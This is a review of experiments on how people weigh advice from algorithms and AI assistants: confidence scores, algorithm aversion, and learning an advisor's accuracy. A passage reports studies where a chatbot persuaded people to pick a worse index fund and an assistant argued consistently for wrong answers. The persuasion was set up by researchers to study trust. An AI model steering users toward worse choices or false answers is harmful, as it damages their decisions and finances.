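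A participant who is right half the time on her own can get 60 questions right by always following the first advisor. With the second, she could follow the advice only when the advisor is 95% sure and use her own answer otherwise. If her errors are unrelated to the advisor's, she will get 80 right. But to do this, she has to realise that the advisor is wrong when it is 75% sure. If she takes the figures literally, she will follow the second advisor every time, because even 75% is better than her own 50%, and get only 60 right.

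Chevrier and Massoni compared human and algorithmic advisors in an experiment that varied the discrimination and calibration of the advisors' confidence. Discrimination was the main influence on whether participants followed the advice and how accurate they were afterwards, while calibration mattered less. Participants whose own confidence was well calibrated relied more on the advisor's stated confidence. This helped them when the advisor's confidence had high discrimination but hurt them when it was miscalibrated, as would be expected of people who take the figures literally.

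Whether the advisor was a person or an algorithm mattered only when discrimination was high and the advisor was overconfident. People were then more likely to follow the algorithm than an equally overconfident human. Perhaps they suspected the human of boasting but read the algorithm's confidence figure as a measurement.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found a larger role for calibration. When 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI that displayed confidence scores, well-calibrated scores improved accuracy by 20%. The two results may be compatible. If an AI's scores vary from puzzle to puzzle, and it is right 90% of the time when it shows 90% and 50% of the time when it shows 50%, the scores also discriminate between its better and worse answers. They need not do so if only its average confidence matches its average accuracy.

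Confidence scores may also keep people from becoming overconfident. In an image-classification experiment with 458 people, *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* finds that AI advice can increase overconfidence, and that showing the AI's certainty about each answer reduces this effect. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues' written explanations raised confidence without raising accuracy.

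People don't necessarily make full use of the scores, though. In Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle study, participants who saw the probability that the AI assigned to each possible answer were right 60.5% of the time, about the same as the AI. The researchers then applied a simple rule to the same responses, accepting the AI's answer if its two highest probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise keeping the participant's. The rule was right 69.5% of the time. It was devised after the experiment, so it probably looks somewhat better than it would on new puzzles, but the probabilities clearly contained useful information that participants had missed. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities did no better than those who saw only the AI's answers.

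### Who wrote the advice and who profits from it

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) tested whether disclosing the source of advice changes its effect on honesty. Advice that encouraged people to lie for money made them lie more, whether an AI or a person had written it, and telling them which had written it made no difference. Disclosure might be expected to make people more wary, especially if the advisor has something to gain. But lying was profitable in this experiment, so knowing the source gave people no financial reason to ignore the advice.

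*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people did have a financial reason to resist persuasion. Participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one strictly better than the other. When an AI chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points, and when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points.

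The chatbot was just as influential when participants read that a bank provided it and that the bank had an interest in their choice. People who know that an advisor would recommend a fund whether or not it was good should ignore the recommendation and compare the funds themselves. Participants could have done this, since one fund was better whatever their attitude to risk. Human advisors with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they were promoting, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

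## Learning an advisor's accuracy from its record

People often have no accuracy figure for an algorithm and must judge it by its record. In the best-known experiments on this, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) found that watching an algorithm perform a task made people less willing to use it, even though it was better at the task than they were.

### Watching the model make forecasts

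In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They used details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience to predict, on a scale of 0 to 100, how well past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 unpaid forecasts and saw the right answer after each. A second saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within 5 points of the right answer earned $1.

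A later study with 1,036 online participants used a task in which the model had a bigger advantage. Participants ranked American states by the number of airline passengers who departed from them. They saw ten unpaid forecasts and bet on one. Two re-analyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number of people in each group who chose the model:

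| Forecasts participants had seen | Chose the model (students) | Chose the model (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 54% |
| Their own | 63% | 60% |
| The model's | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

The model was more accurate than participants in both tasks. Its forecasts for students missed by 22 points on average, compared with 27 for participants, and would have earned $1.78 instead of $1.38. In the airline task, it missed by 4.3 places, compared with 8.3 for participants.

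In another study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Again, seeing the model perform made them less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own forecasts can't fully explain this.

### Better beliefs, worse choices

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Seeing the algorithm's forecasts reduced confidence in the algorithm in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human's forecasts reduced confidence in the human in only one.

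The participants' estimates suggest an additional explanation. In the first study, those who had seen no forecasts thought the model would come within 5 points of the truth 47% of the time, when the true figure was 18%. Those who had watched the model estimated 28%, or 37% if they had also seen their own forecasts. Watching the model made these estimates more accurate, but both groups still thought their own forecasts would come that close about a third of the time, when the true figure was 14%. Someone who overestimates both their own accuracy and the model's can make a worse choice after correcting only their belief about the model.

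This can't explain everything, because three-quarters of the participants who had seen both sets of forecasts bet on themselves, although as a group they still rated the model slightly above themselves (37% against 32%). Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

It is also unclear whether people forgive human errors more readily. In the airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves 17. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15 from it, and those who had seen only their own forecasts expected 8 from themselves. Both estimates fell by about half. The true figures were 6 for the model and 2 for the participants. The model may have disappointed people more because they had expected more of it.

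### An average or a list of results

Later work has narrowed the finding. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economics questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written each one. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people used an imperfect algorithm more if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

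How people learn about an algorithm's errors may also affect how much they follow its advice. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) reports five experiments in which people mostly followed an algorithm's advice more than identical advice from a human. Showing them the algorithm's past errors as a single aggregate figure did not weaken this preference, but a more detailed display of its past performance did. The paper suggests that the detailed display took more mental effort, which interfered with their use of the advice.

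Another possibility is that a list of results draws attention to each miss, which an average hides. Dietvorst's participants saw the misses one at a time. Tse and colleagues' students read the algorithm's average error first, and those who then saw its errors on the practice graphs used it no less than those who did not.

### What ten answers can show

An average is also easier to use because people don't have to work it out from a noisy record. Suppose an advisor is equally likely to be right 60% or 75% of the time, and a participant sees whether it gets each of ten questions right. The possible records include:

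| Right answers out of 10 | Chance if accuracy is 60% | Chance if accuracy is 75% | Probability that accuracy is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 6% | 23% |
| 6 | 25% | 15% | 37% |
| 7 | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| 8 | 12% | 28% | 70% |
| 9 | 4% | 19% | 82% |

Seven right answers are almost as likely with one advisor as with the other, so the participant learns very little from them. Her best strategy is to guess that the advisor is 75% accurate whenever it gets seven or more right, which would identify it correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. She would need about 50 questions to reach 87%, and about 100 to reach 95%. If she watched one advisor of each kind answer ten questions, the less accurate one would do at least as well as the other nearly a third of the time.

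She should therefore be slow to give up on an advisor. Suppose she is right 65% of the time on her own. Before seeing any answers, she expects the advisor to be right 67.5% of the time, so she should follow it. If it then gets four out of ten wrong, her estimate falls to 65.5%, still just above her own accuracy, so she should keep following it unless it makes a fifth mistake.

The same problem affected Dietvorst's participants. Of the 90 people in the first study who saw both sets of forecasts, 29 did at least as well as the model over 15 students. Their records were misleading, so betting on themselves was understandable. In the airline task, where the model's advantage was larger, this happened to only about one participant in ten. But in the first study and the large airline study, even people who had seen the model outperform them chose it less often than those who had never seen it perform,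 so misleading records don't explain the main result.

### Judging an advisor without feedback

All of this assumes that people find out the right answers. When they don't, they can still notice how often an advisor agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied when agreement is a good substitute for knowing the right answers.

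Suppose there are two possible answers and the participant and the advisor make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = p_i × p_a + (1 − p_i) × (1 − p_a)

where p_i is the participant's own accuracy and p_a the advisor's. A participant who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80% advisor on 63% of questions and with a 60% advisor on 54%. The better advisor agrees with her more, but a gap of 20 points in accuracy has shrunk to one of 8 points in agreement. She needs perhaps six or seven times as many questions to detect it as she would with feedback.

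The gap shrinks further as her own accuracy falls. If she is right 60% of the time, the gap is only 4 percentage points. If she is guessing, both advisors agree with her half the time, and she can't learn anything from agreement. This is why participants in the lie-detection experiment, who did little better than chance, learned so little from seeing the AI's guesses beside their own.

A participant can also underestimate the advisor by treating every disagreement as the advisor's mistake. She will then conclude that the 80% advisor is right only 63% of the time. Since she is right 71% of the time herself, she will ignore an advisor who is more accurate than she is.

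She can judge the advisors better by taking her own confidence into account. Suppose she is right 95% of the time on the half of the questions where she feels sure, and 47% of the time on the rest. When she feels sure, the better advisor agrees with her 77% of the time and the worse one 59%. On the other questions, the two agree with her almost equally often. She should therefore count disagreement heavily against an advisor when she is sure of her answer, and hardly at all when she is guessing.

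Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people could learn this way. They briefly showed 46 participants two boxes of dots and asked which box had more, adjusting the difficulty so that each participant was right about 71% of the time. After answering, participants heard from one of four advisors and could revise their answer and their confidence in it. A computer generated the advice, but the researchers presented the advisors as people, each with a photograph of a woman's face and a recorded voice.

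Two of the advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers. Both groups moved their answers further towards the advice of the more accurate advisors, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Each participant heard from each advisor about 100 times, far more often than in most of the experiments on algorithms.

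### Advisors who make the same mistakes

Agreement misleads people when they and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes. In a second experiment, with 46 new participants, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately by programming each advisor to respond to whether the participant's first answer was right. For every ten questions, of which a participant would get about seven right, the advisors behaved as follows:

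| Advisor | Agreed with right answers (of 7) | Agreed with wrong answers (of 3) | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agreeing | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, disagreeing | 5.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agreeing | 5.5 | 2.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, disagreeing | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

The inaccurate advisor who usually agreed was the most misleading. She agreed with 79% of the participant's right answers and 83% of the wrong ones, so her agreement should have made the participant slightly less confident.

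Participants who received feedback said they trusted the accurate advisors more. They also trusted the advisors who agreed with them somewhat more, although the feedback gave them no reason to. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on agreement and showed no sign of depending on accuracy.

Even without feedback, accurate advisors influenced people's answers more than inaccurate ones, though this effect was only just significant and was weaker than the effect of agreement. Pescetelli and Yeung show that a simple model that weights agreement by confidence can distinguish the accurate advisors from the inaccurate ones in this experiment.

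But people may have behaved this way without learning anything about the advisors. They tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, and an accurate advisor disagrees mostly with wrong answers. She may therefore change more minds just because she tends to disagree when people are less sure.

### Choosing whom to ask

If people have learned which advisor is better, they should ask that one when they can choose. Jaquiery tested this in *Psychology of advisor choice*, using experiments whose instructions simply called the sources "advisors". In the first, 50 people did the dots task without feedback while they got to know two advisors, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. They then chose which advisor to hear from on each question.

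Participants picked the better advisor 57% of the time, which is reliably above chance but a weak preference. They picked whichever advisor was at the top of the screen more often, 65% of the time.

In the second experiment, 62 people judged whether historical events had happened before or after a given date. They answered 14 questions with each advisor, and about half of them got feedback. Later, those with feedback picked the better advisor 67% of the time, compared with 45% for those without it, which was no different from chance.

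The agreement formula helps explain the second figure. Participants were right about 60% of the time on their own, so the better advisor should have agreed with them about 4 percentage points more often than the worse one, or less than one extra agreement over 14 questions.

The first figure has a different problem, because the better advisor was always at the top of the screen, which Jaquiery notes may have influenced the choices. But a fixed preference for the top position would have affected both groups, so it doesn't easily explain the 22-point gap between them.

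The better advisor also had more influence on people's answers, and the difference in influence was about the same with and without feedback. People without feedback followed the better advisor more but did not seek that advisor out. This fits the idea that advisors can differ in influence before people have learned which one is better.

In a third experiment, again with dots and without feedback, both advisors were right 71% of the time, but one agreed with participants on 77% of questions and the other on 52%. Participants chose the more agreeable advisor 61% of the time, although the other was a better guide to when they could rely on their own answers. When the less agreeable advisor agreed with them, participants were right about 90% of the time, compared with 77% for the more agreeable one. When either advisor disagreed, participants were right about half the time.

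### An AI assistant that was always wrong

The advisors in these experiments gave one-line answers. A language model can also argue for its answer, which might give people more evidence about its quality but might also persuade them of something false. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

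Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the assistant argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth tested how much the assistant's record affected its influence.

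With feedback after each conversation, people went along with the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two assistants were equally persuasive. People who had just heard four false arguments in a row were no more sceptical of the next one.

The participants had little knowledge with which to judge the advisor. When the researchers tested the questions on 90 students, the students answered 47% correctly, and their average confidence was 64%. People who do no better than chance can't judge an advisor's accuracy by how often it agrees with them, and those who are confident in wrong answers may mistake an accurate advisor for an inaccurate one, or the reverse.

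Feedback worked quickly here partly because the assistants' accuracy was so extreme. An advisor who is right 60% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting four questions in a row wrong, so four failures are strong evidence of a bad advisor. Smaller differences were harder to learn. In the first experiment, with 123 participants, the always-right assistant changed people's confidence more than the one that was right half the time, but the difference between the half-right and always-wrong assistants was not significant.

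Reliance on the AI started high and fell when people saw evidence of errors, rather than growing gradually as the AI gave good advice. In the fourth experiment, which also gave feedback, people trusted AI advisors more than human ones (83% against 65%), and a good record helped the AI more than it helped humans. This need not contradict Dietvorst's result, because the always-right assistant had made no mistakes that could lower people's trust.

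### Bids after one, three or five errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much money people would bid to use an AI tool after seeing its record. The 577 American participants saw the tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed. They then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors, and bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. They would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

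Participants bid an average of 27 cents for the tool after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If they had taken the success rates of 90%, 70% and 50% at face value, the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to them. That value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. The average bids were also all below these values, perhaps because participants disliked the risk or doubted that they could describe the diagram well enough.

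Some caution was sensible, since ten attempts are too few to estimate a tool's true success rate well. But to justify such a small response, participants would have needed earlier experience equivalent to more than 20 further attempts. Similarly, people's valuations in Ambuehl and Li's experiment rose too slowly with accuracy, even though they knew the exact figure. The bids of Hanaki's students also improved little after they saw the results of their purchases.

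Anthis and colleagues also had the tool fail on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. They expected failures on easy diagrams to be more damaging, because current AI systems can surprise people by failing at things humans find easy. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

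That result doesn't show whether people noticed the pattern. A participant who realised that the tool failed only on simple diagrams should have bid less for help with those and more for help with complex ones. If she could bid on both kinds, her average bid might not have changed.
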